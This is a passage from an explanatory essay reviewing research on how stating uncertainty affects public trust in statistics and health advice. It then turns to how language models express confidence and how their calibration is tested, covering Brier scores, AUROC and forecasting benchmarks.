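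*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a scale up to seven, was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

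Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (d = 0.15), and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. Suppose we pick at random one reader who saw only the estimate and one who also saw the range. If ratings follow a bell curve, the first will trust the number more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range had no effect. With the sentence in place of the range, this rises to about 65%. Trust in the source hardly changed with a range (d = 0.03) and fell slightly with the sentence (d = 0.21).

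The comparison between the range and the sentence tests more than numbers against words, because the sentence gave no idea of how far off the figure might be. Readers could imagine a much larger error than the range allowed, and they rated the number as more uncertain. A sentence such as "the true figure is almost certainly within 5% of this" might have done as well as the range. Single words had no effect. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" found the number no more uncertain than readers who saw "116,000".

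Van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the width of a range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. This is worrying for anyone who gives a range without explaining it, since most people have no idea whether 71,000 either way is a lot for an unemployment figure.

On 15 October 2019 the team repeated the test on the live BBC News website. Readers of an article about the labour market saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those shown the range found the figure slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19), but trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist just as much. The respondents were volunteers who already thought highly of the statisticians. The test supports the finding that ranges do little to reduce trust, but it can't support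 the finding that vague words reduce trust because it did not include the vague sentence.

The pandemic was a harder test because the numbers were frightening and the ranges were wide. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. All participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The vague sentence also lowered trust in the source, though only by 0.12 points, while the range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the source.

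An earlier experiment had found that people expressed less general trust in scientists when a forecast of COVID-19 deaths came as a range. Kerr and colleagues therefore tested whether forecasts were different by giving 2,309 people in the UK either the current number of daily deaths, about 555, or a forecast of 591 for the following week with a range of 371 to 1,081. The ranges did not significantly reduce trust in the numbers or their source. The vague sentence again lowered trust in the numbers (d = 0.25), but not in their source.

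Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the 28 studies had also found no effect. Trust may still rise in some settings and fall in others, but these results give little support to the belief that admitting uncertainty ruins a communicator's reputation.

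Some people even prefer messages that state uncertainty. For *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications*, Wegwarth, Wagner and colleagues (2020) showed 2,011 German residents four versions of a pandemic message in July 2020. The version with the most uncertainty, expressed in both words and numbers, was the most popular, with 32% of first choices. Another 22% chose uncertainty in words only, 21% chose a message that didn't mention uncertainty, and 25% chose one that explicitly denied it. Wegwarth and colleagues conclude that a majority wanted openness, but that majority (54%) combines the first two groups. Nearly half preferred a message without uncertainty, and preferring a message does not necessarily mean trusting it. People who thought the government's measures were exaggerated were somewhat more likely than others to say that the most uncertain version would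 motivate them to comply (39% against 34%).

### Saying that the evidence is weak

A range covers only the error that a statistician can calculate, not the possibility that the studies behind the number are poor. GRADE and similar systems express that possibility with a label, and labels affect readers more than ranges do.

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two trials with 2,140 Americans. Participants saw a graphic showing that eye protection cut the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission from 16% to 5.5%. In the second trial, some also read that the quality of the evidence was high, others that it was low, and the rest saw no label. Average trust in the information was 4.68 with the "high" label, 4.48 with no label and 4.07 with the "low" label. Trust was significantly lower with the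 "low" label than with no label (d = 0.25), but the difference between the "high" label and no label was not statistically significant. The "low" label also made people think eye protection was less effective (d = 0.19). In the first trial, the "low" label reduced people's intention to wear eye protection compared with the "high" label, but in the second it made no clear difference.

Readers should trust weak evidence less, so the label had the right effect, although Schneider and colleagues describe the result as an ethical dilemma for health agencies. The lower rating for effectiveness is also defensible, since a claim that goggles prevent two thirds of infections is more likely to be exaggerated if it comes from poor studies. Communicators should be more troubled by the group that saw no label, which treated the evidence much as if it were good. An adviser that reports an effect but omits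 the quality of the evidence therefore misleads most of its readers, even if everything it writes is true.

*Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022), from the same Cambridge group, found that giving a reason for the rating did not change people's reactions. Labeling the quality "uncertain" had about the same effect as labeling it "low". Giving the reason probably won't restore trust, but it may still be worthwhile because users need it to judge whether the weakness matters for their own case.

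### News that experts disagree

People seem to react worse to disagreement among experts than to gaps in what experts know. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) collected 68 experiments from 48 publications, with 38,947 participants. They sorted the messages into four types: gaps in knowledge, quantified error, disagreement, and the general point that science may change. Seventeen of the publications found that reporting disagreement had a negative effect, and they report no positive effects. Reporting quantified error had positive effects or none, except in a 1995 study of chemical hazards, where giving ranges raised trust but made the source seem less expert.

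The contrast is smaller than it looks because Gustafson and Rice count several different outcomes as negative. In many of the 17 publications, readers came to see scientists as less certain or became less certain themselves, which is a sensible response to learning that scientists disagree. The message or its source lost credibility in only about four of the 17.

A later analysis, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), also found a smaller difference. It pooled 43 articles and found that disagreement lowered credibility by 0.08 standard deviations and quantified error by 0.06, neither of which was distinguishable from zero. Admitting the limits of scientific knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09). So disagreement probably does lower credibility more than a range does, but the average effect is small.

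How a disagreement is described also affects a source's credibility. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, cites an experiment that used the possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease as its example. Sources were less credible when half of the experts affirmed the link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. Both descriptions can be true of the same field. An adviser on airborne spread could have first said that nobody had yet measured its share of infections, which both sides accepted, and then described the dispute. Omitting the dispute to protect trust would have repeated the mistake in SAGE's minutes.

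Readers also differ in ways that averages don't show. In one of the experiments that Gustafson and Rice reviewed, news that scientists disagreed about a vaccine's safety made supporters of vaccination more supportive and opponents less supportive. But Van der Bles and colleagues found that people for and against immigration reacted in the same way to uncertainty in immigration figures. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, hypothesised that stating uncertainty reduces trust most among people whose views the evidence supports. This is plausible because a caveat weakens a claim they like, while a sceptic may take it as a sign of honesty.

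*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022) reports a UK test of two messages about COVID-19 vaccines. One called the vaccines "safe and effective" and encouraged people to have one. The other was framed as help with the decision and gave harms and uncertainties alongside the benefits. Readers overall found the two about equally trustworthy, but those with neutral or negative views of vaccines trusted the balanced one more. Officials who simplify their message to win over doubters may therefore make doubters trust it less.

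### Warning people that advice may change

These experiments mostly measure trust a minute or two after the message. During the pandemic, health agencies lost trust over months, as new findings contradicted their confident statements. An honest caveat might reduce trust slightly at first but prevent a larger loss later.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested how people respond to stated uncertainty about a vaccine. They ran the study with 328 people in the UK in November 2020, before most of the public had heard how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and would "significantly drive down the infection rate". The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not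 allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then learned of better research that put the figure nearer 40%.

After the announcement, readers of the version that stated the uncertainty and readers of the confident version trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. After the bad news, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but fell further among those who had read the confident version (d = 0.34 for each).

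This is good evidence against overconfidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of admitting uncertainty. The true figure was 20 points below the confident estimate and only 10 below the bottom of the range, so the cautious representative was also less wrong, and the confident one had promised more. Neither told people that the estimate might change.

Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner found a similar trade-off in *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science* (2020), which reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on the models used to forecast the pandemic. Downplaying a model's uncertainty could raise support for using it in the short term, but a later reversal in the projections could shrink that gain or reduce trust in science. Stressing the uncertainty also lowered trust in some contexts. Criticism of the models from Democrats did more damage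 than criticism from Republicans.

Jeremy Gretton and colleagues at the University of Waterloo tested an explicit warning in *A Brief Forewarning Intervention Overcomes Negative Effects of Salient Changes in COVID-19 Guidance* (2021). In their second study, with 1,399 participants, reminding people that the guidance had been inconsistent lowered their opinion of health authorities and their willingness to take precautions. A short warning that guidance can be expected to change removed this effect. But participants read the warning and the reminder in one sitting, about changes they had already lived through, and reported only opinions and intentions. The study therefore doesn't show whether a warning given months before a change would soften people's reaction to it.

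Warning readers that a finding may change seems to do little harm. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which a note that an estimate of national income was likely to be revised had no effect on trust in the estimate's source. Gustafson and Rice found only four publications that tested messages saying that "things may change". Two reported some positive effects, one reported none, and one, on vaccines, reported a negative effect. On this evidence, an adviser should give the warning, mainly because it is true, but should not expect it to give much protection.

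People who feel misled about one topic may also become sceptical of related ones. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that important information had been missing. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so the survey is better evidence that these respondents were unhappy with the communication than that it made them more sceptical.

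### When the answer comes from an AI

An official who keeps the public's trust has usually succeeded, but a chatbot may keep a user's trust and still fail, because users should not rely on its wrong answers. Experiments on AI therefore measure whether people trust the right answers more than the wrong ones.

By default, people trust too many of the answers that language models give. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed participants questions with answers and explanations from language models, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than participants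 could, so useful information was not reaching users.

Steyvers and colleagues then rewrote the explanations to match those probabilities, with openings such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence moved closer to the models' accuracy, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording helped because it varied with the model's confidence. If the models had hedged almost at random, the same phrases would have moved readers' trust in the wrong direction about as often as in the right one.

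Models seldom write this way unless prompted. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that models tend not to express uncertainty even when they are wrong, and that users rely on a plain statement much as they rely on one marked as certain. Readers responded the same way to Schneider's unlabelled graphic. Zhou and colleagues also found that the human ratings developers use for preference training are biased against texts that express uncertainty, so training on them would teach a model to sound certain.

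Readers also respond to hedges differently in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied English and four other languages. Models were overconfident in all five, and often expressed certainty in wrong answers. They hedged most in Japanese and sounded most certain in German and Mandarin. But readers of Japanese were more likely than readers of English to rely on an answer despite a hedge, perhaps because hedging is so common in polite Japanese. A developer who only translated the English hedges and counted them would therefore overestimate how well Japanese users were protected.

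#### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) compared AI answers that express doubt as the system's own with answers that present it as a fact about the world. In their experiment, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When the system's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its errors, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

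Steyvers and colleagues support the general result. They also used the first person and found that readers responded sensibly, but they did not compare it with impersonal wording, so there is much less evidence for the advantage of "I". Expressing doubt also helps only up to a point. Zhengtao Xu and colleagues (2025) had 156 people play a word-guessing game with an AI partner, and those whose partner expressed a medium level of uncertainty trusted it more and played better than those whose partner expressed a lot or a little. This is limited evidence about medicine, because the task was a word game and each group had only about 26 people.

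Kim's result is hard to apply to unsettled science. Her questions had known answers, so "I'm not sure" was an honest report of the model's uncertainty. On the origin of COVID-19, the same words would present the field's uncertainty as the model's own. "It's not clear" is more accurate, but readers seem to overlook phrases like it. A better sentence would say who doesn't know and what evidence they lack: "Researchers have not been able to establish this, because China has not released the early patient data." No experiment described here has tested such a sentence on AI users, though the test would be easy to run.

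### Caveats that people will notice

Many AI products warn under every answer that the system can make mistakes. This is true, but it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 have a warning, an answer with a warning has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as if there were no warnings. If the chatbot instead puts a warning on 20 answers, and those include 8 of the 10 wrong ones, an answer with a warning has a 40% chance of being wrong, and one without has a 2.5% chance.

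People learn to ignore warnings that are usually irrelevant. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital software that alerts doctors to unsafe prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Some of the overrides were justified, but a doctor who dismisses nine alerts out of ten will eventually dismiss one that mattered. Chatbot users have even less reason to read a disclaimer that is the same in every answer.

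Developers can also go wrong by removing caveats. Readers assume that a claim without a caveat has strong evidence behind it, so removing some caveats to make the rest more noticeable is safe only if the remaining ones are on the right claims. This is hard to ensure when a model's hedges vary so little with its confidence. Until that improves, it is safer to tie a caveat to something the adviser can find in a source, such as a wide confidence interval, a published rating of low certainty or a disagreement between two named bodies.

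A caveat should sit beside the claim it qualifies. In an answer about masks, it belongs with the estimate of how many infections a mask policy prevents, not with the statement that a well-fitting respirator filters out most small particles. If the whole answer begins with "the science on masks is uncertain", the user will either doubt that respirators work as filters or ignore the caveat because they have seen the phrase many times before.

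## Testing whether stated confidence is accurate

A stated confidence helps users only if it matches how often the adviser is right. A tester can't judge this from a single outcome, as with NERVTAG's "realistic possibility", so the test needs many claims known to be true or false.

### Calibration and discrimination

An adviser is calibrated if, for every probability p, a fraction p of the claims it rates at p are true. Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones, even if the probabilities themselves are inaccurate. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5.

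The Brier score measures both at once. For N claims, it is (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − θᵢ)², where pᵢ is the stated probability of claim i, and θᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

Two forecasters assess the same ten claims, five of which are true. The first gives every claim 50%. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because half of the claims are true, but nobody could use the forecasts to decide which claims to believe. The AUROC is 0.5, and the Brier score is 0.25 because the gap between forecast and outcome is always 0.5. The second forecaster gives 80% to five claims, of which four are true, and 20% to the other five, of which one is true. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has an AUROC of 0.8. Eight of the squared gaps are 0.04 and two are 0.64, so the Brier score is 0.16.

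Suppose someone sorts the claims the same way but says 40% and 5% instead of 80% and 20%. The ranking is just as good, but the numbers are much too low. The Brier score is 0.251, slightly worse than the score for saying 50% every time.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these effects by showing that the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of claims given that probability that were true. Resolution is how far those shares spread around the overall share of true claims, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share. The 80/20 forecaster scores 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16, and the 40/5 forecaster scores 0.091 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.251. Anyone with a record of past results could correct the second set of forecasts by reading "40%" as 80% and "5%" as 20%, but no such correction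 can help the forecaster who always says 50%.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the same point about AI. A model that always gave its average accuracy as its confidence would get a perfect score on a calibration test, but its users would learn nothing about which answers to check.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and states a probability p. The expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which simplifies to (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is lowest when p is 0.7, so the forecaster does best by stating what they believe. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if this holds for every possible belief.

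Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. That is lowest at p = 1, so the forecaster would do best by claiming certainty. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −log of the probability they gave to what happened, is strictly proper like the Brier score but penalises extreme mistakes much more heavily. Someone who gives 0% to a claim that proves true loses 1 point under the Brier rule and infinitely many under the logarithmic one.

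Proper scoring rules encourage honest forecasts only from people who want a good average score. In a contest that rewards only the single best score, exaggerating confidence can improve a forecaster's chance of winning, because a bold forecaster who gets lucky beats a careful one.

### How well experts forecast the pandemic

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public to forecast four quantities for the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). For each quantity, participants gave a best guess and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure.

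| Quantity by 31 December 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median guess | Public's median guess | Outcome inside experts' ranges | Outcome inside public's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

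All the figures in the last two columns should have been near 75%. The experts were overconfident, and the public far more so. Skill with numbers explains only part of the difference. Even among the most numerate quarter of the public, the outcomes fell inside people's ranges just 10% to 27% of the time.

The survey is a harsh test in some ways. All four quantities come from one pandemic, so anyone who failed to foresee the second wave was likely to miss both deaths and infections. The number of deaths also depended on government decisions still to come. And the experts were volunteers from social media, including 65 statisticians, 19 epidemiologists and only one virologist, so the results may not hold for the scientists who advised ministers. Still, an AI adviser that had accurately repeated these experts' ranges in 2020 would have been badly overconfident.

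Even here, the answer key relied partly on estimates, and only the deaths were counted. Recchia and colleagues calculated the number of infections by dividing the deaths by an estimated fatality rate from Imperial College London, and both fatality rates relied on the same team's estimates.

### Results that models can't have seen

An unsettled question has no known answer to check a model's confidence against, so researchers have to test models on substitutes. One substitute is questions that were settled after a model's training ended. The tester already knows the result, but the model has to predict it, as a scientist would before the experiment.

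*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested whether 15 models, without web access, could predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from descriptions of their set-ups. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts in the same subfields about 20%. The models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how predictable each outcome was without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The models did get more answers right on the questions that the experts had rated as predictable, so some of their answers deserved more confidence than others, but their own ratings did not identify which. The paper calls this poor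 calibration, but it is a failure of discrimination, because a rating from 1 to 5 is not a probability.

Models did much better in a later economics study. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave them the plans that researchers had registered for 36 studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to predict 1,459 effects that became public in 2026. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered the 862 questions that came from papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect in the other papers. The models' 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time and tended to be wider for effects that were harder to predict.

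The difference may come from the models, since the strongest ones in *SciPredict* were GPT-5.2 and its contemporaries. It may also come from the task, since Vivalt asked for full ranges instead of a rating. Most effects in economics trials are small, so a modest range around a small positive number will often be right. The 862 questions also came from only 21 papers, and effects from the same trial tend to rise and fall together. Good calibration on economics trials is therefore weak evidence about how a model will do in chemistry.

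A model may also have seen results that its testers think are new, because scientists circulate drafts and give talks before they publish. Vivalt excluded studies whose findings had appeared earlier, and some models recalled results from the excluded papers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after a model's documented cutoff. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) collected forecasts of 79 new results immediately after the papers appeared, before search engines had indexed them.

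Unpublished experiments avoid the problem almost completely, but they take a lot of work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used 35 research ideas that had never been on the internet. Experts spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, which produced 33 comparisons between a new method and an existing one. The AI system picked the better method in 21 of the 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

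All these tests contain only questions that one study could answer within months, and more data won't fix that limitation. A model that is well calibrated on next month's trials may not be well calibrated on a question like where COVID-19 came from, which scientists still can't answer after more than six years.

### Replications, panels and consistency

Forecasting whether a published finding will hold up when someone repeats the study is closer to asking whether a claim is true. According to *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), pooled forecasts from several language models can match or approach those of human crowds. But in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) forecast replications in economics, psychology and social science from only the original study's p-value (how often chance alone would produce a result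 at least that extreme) and an estimate of how large real effects in the field tend to be. Their forecasts had a better Brier score than prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome. An AI system that reads the whole paper should have to beat this simple method before anyone credits it with judgment.

Replication results are also a noisy measure of whether a claim is true. In experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has only about a one in four chance of being significant again in a study of the same size. Vu and Faridani calculate that the true effect behind such a finding has a 16% chance of being close to zero. A successful replication lowers this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%. A model that endorsed the original claim would therefore usually have been right even if the replication failed.

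When no experiment will soon settle a question, a developer could ask a model to forecast what a future panel of experts will conclude. For example, the developer could record the model's probability that Cochrane's next review of masks will change its certainty rating, then wait for the review. The closest tested method is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters in one group earn points for predicting another group's answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. People scored this way were more accurate than people with no such incentive, and not significantly less accurate than people scored on the actual outcomes. A related approach judges forecasters by comparing their answers with each other's. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used this approach to decide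 which forecasters to weight most heavily, which made pooled forecasts more accurate in 14 sets of human predictions.

These methods reward agreement, which is good evidence of truth only if the forecasters' errors are independent. A forecaster asked in March 2020 what WHO would say about airborne spread would have scored well by answering "not airborne", even though the virus does spread through the air. Language models trained on much the same text would be especially likely to make the same mistakes. Asking an adviser to predict a panel's conclusions is a fair test of whether the adviser knows what experts think, but it doesn't test whether the experts are right.

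One way to test an adviser's confidence doesn't require knowing the right answer. The probabilities of rival answers to one question should add up to 1, and a claim can't be less probable than another claim that implies it. If an adviser gives a 60% chance that COVID-19 reached humans through an animal sold at a market, it must give at least a 60% chance to an animal origin of any kind. Matta and colleagues ran such checks on an open model, Qwen-30B, using factual questions. When the model stated its confidence in each of its different answers to the same question, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average. They also measured confidence by how often the model repeated an answer. By that measure, 31% of the time the model was less confident on a question than on a harder one that included it. An adviser can pass these checks and still be wrong, but if it fails them, it has no consistent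 set of probabilities to test.

### Whether one probability is enough

Some statisticians and philosophers think a single probability is the wrong answer when there is little evidence, because a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. For the bent coin, 50% can rest on a thousand tosses or on none. They would use an imprecise probability, a range such as 20% to 70% that narrows as evidence arrives.

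The ranges in the pandemic survey were for quantities, and the number of deaths eventually fell either inside a range or outside it. An imprecise probability is for a yes-or-no claim, which turns out either true or false, so the outcome can't be checked against the range in the same way.

Peter Walley, a statistician, proposed a rule for such ranges in the 1990s. After h successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial runs from h/(n + s) to (h + s)/(n + s), where s, often 1 or 2, sets how cautious the range is. With s = 2, the range is 0% to 100% before any trials, 42% to 58% after 5 successes in 10, and 49.9% to 50.1% after 500 in 1,000. A single estimate would be 50% in all three cases.

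People also seem to reason in ways that single probabilities can't capture. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that black is less likely than red, and the second that it is more likely. Defenders of ranges think these people are sensibly avoiding odds they don't know, while others think these people are making a mistake.

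The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that using ranges of probabilities leads to bad decisions. Suppose one bet on a claim loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability for the claim will accept at least one bet, because the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. But someone whose range is 10% to 80% could turn down each bet as it comes and miss the guaranteed $5. One reply is that a sensible person who knows both bets are coming will take both, whatever they think of each one. That works for bets announced in advance, but people seldom know in advance which decisions they will face.

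Probability ranges are harder to test than single probabilities, because a forecaster who says "0% to 100%" about everything can never be wrong. Teddy Seidenfeld and two colleagues proved in 2012 that no scoring rule that gives a single number can be strictly proper for ranges, so no such rule can reward honest ranges the way the Brier score rewards honest probabilities.

Developers should therefore test models on single probabilities, even for questions with little evidence. In an answer to a user, a range is often better if it has a definite basis. For example, surveyed experts put the probability that COVID-19 came from a research accident at 21%, while the German intelligence service put it at 80% to 95%. A user learns more from seeing both estimates with their sources than from a single number between them.

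### Weighing biological evidence piece by piece

The most detailed test of how models turn scientific evidence into probabilities is EDB-Bio, from MIT and the company Edison Scientific. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which is built from public data on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. EDB-Bio has 96,000 hypotheses for training models and another 6,000 for testing them, each based on a real measurement that the model doesn't see.

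In one case, the hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The model sees the results of up to 16 other experiments per hypothesis. Here, the drug had lowered the gene's activity in some lung cells and raised it by a similar amount in some skin cells. The model then gives the probability that the hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. In this case, the experiment did support it.

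Half of the test hypotheses were true, so a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, scoring 0.277 and 0.288. Both ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but the probabilities they gave were too low. Results varied by field. Opus 5 scored 0.202 on genetic variants, clearly better than a constant 50%, but 0.338 on drugs.

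Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident, meaning that the models set the probability that a hypothesis was true too low. This is partly a product of the test, in which half the hypotheses are true. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and about 10% of the pairings of a gene with a cell line show that the cells need the gene. Probabilities that are realistic for laboratory work will therefore look too low on the test. Going from a setting where 9% of hypotheses are true to one where half are true multiplies the odds of each by about ten, so a hypothesis with a 9% probability in the first setting should have a 50% probability in the second. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse.

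#### How far new evidence moved the models

Igoe and colleagues also revealed the evidence one piece at a time and recorded the models' probability after each piece. On average, the models moved in the right direction, up after supporting evidence and down after contrary evidence. The researchers measured the size of these moves in log-odds. A move from 20% to 50%, for example, takes the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. They then compared the moves with how often the hypotheses proved true. A slope of 1 in this comparison means the moves were the right size, and a lower slope means the model overreacted.

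Every model had a slope below 1. The worst was an untrained version of the open model Qwen3, at 0.13, so its moves were about eight times too large in log-odds. When it went from 20% to 50%, the evidence typically justified going only to about 23%. Part of this apparent overreaction may be noise, because a model that writes its probabilities as text gives slightly different numbers each time. The models also misjudged which evidence mattered. In the drug experiments, they gave too little weight, by the expert biologists' ranking, to results from other drugs that work the same way as the one in question. Opus 5 gave too much weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects.

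#### What training on a proper scoring rule changed

Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 on the 96,000 hypotheses with proper scoring rules. Using the Brier score as the reward lowered the model's Brier score from 0.334 to 0.193. A version trained with the logarithmic score, which outputs a number directly instead of writing it as text, did best, with a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820. Much of its lead over the larger models came from better calibration. When the researchers corrected every model's probabilities using known outcomes from the same field, the best of the trained models scored 0.171 and Opus 5 scored 0.200. This correction removed about 70% of the gap between them, and the remaining 30% reflects the trained model's better ranking of the hypotheses.

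The version with the best Brier score still overreacted, with a slope of 0.41. The version trained to write its probability immediately had a slope of 0.89, the only slope statistically compatible with 1. A model can therefore score well on its final answers and still overreact to new studies, which matters for an adviser whose users ask about the latest finding.

Igoe and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to a new field by training models on two fields and testing them on the third. These models kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The researchers acknowledge that even the calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in each field were true.

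The training also seemed to help in choosing experiments. A method that used the trained model to work out which experiment would be most informative gained about 2.5 times as much information from its first experiment as the best model that simply picked one. But the researchers measured information with the same trained model, which favours the method. On a fairer measure, how fast belief in the correct answer grew, the method was only slightly ahead of Opus 5.

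### Long scientific answers

Each EDB-Bio answer is a single number, but an AI adviser usually writes several paragraphs. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested confidence in longer answers, using 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 openly available models. The answers averaged about 290 to 2,400 word fragments, depending on the question set.

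Researchers compared four ways of measuring a model's confidence. The first asks the model to state the probability that its answer is correct. The second asks it to judge the answer true or false and uses the probability it assigns to "true". The third combines the probabilities of the individual words. The fourth asks the same question ten times and counts how often the model reaches the same conclusion. Only the fourth was well calibrated. Stated probabilities clustered around a few high values, and in models trained to follow instructions they had no visible relation to accuracy. OpenAI's open models did somewhat better on the hardest questions.

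Training models to follow instructions seems to contribute to overconfidence. When models had to choose among options A to D, many of those with this training put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Among models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and kept more realistic probabilities, while OpenAI's open models settled on one option early.

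A developer could set the confidence an adviser displays by running the model ten times and comparing its answers. But Müller and colleagues checked only the final conclusion of each answer, and they used only questions with known answers. A long answer about masks may contain twenty separate claims, and agreement on the conclusion doesn't show which of those claims are sound.

### Why quiz results need not carry over

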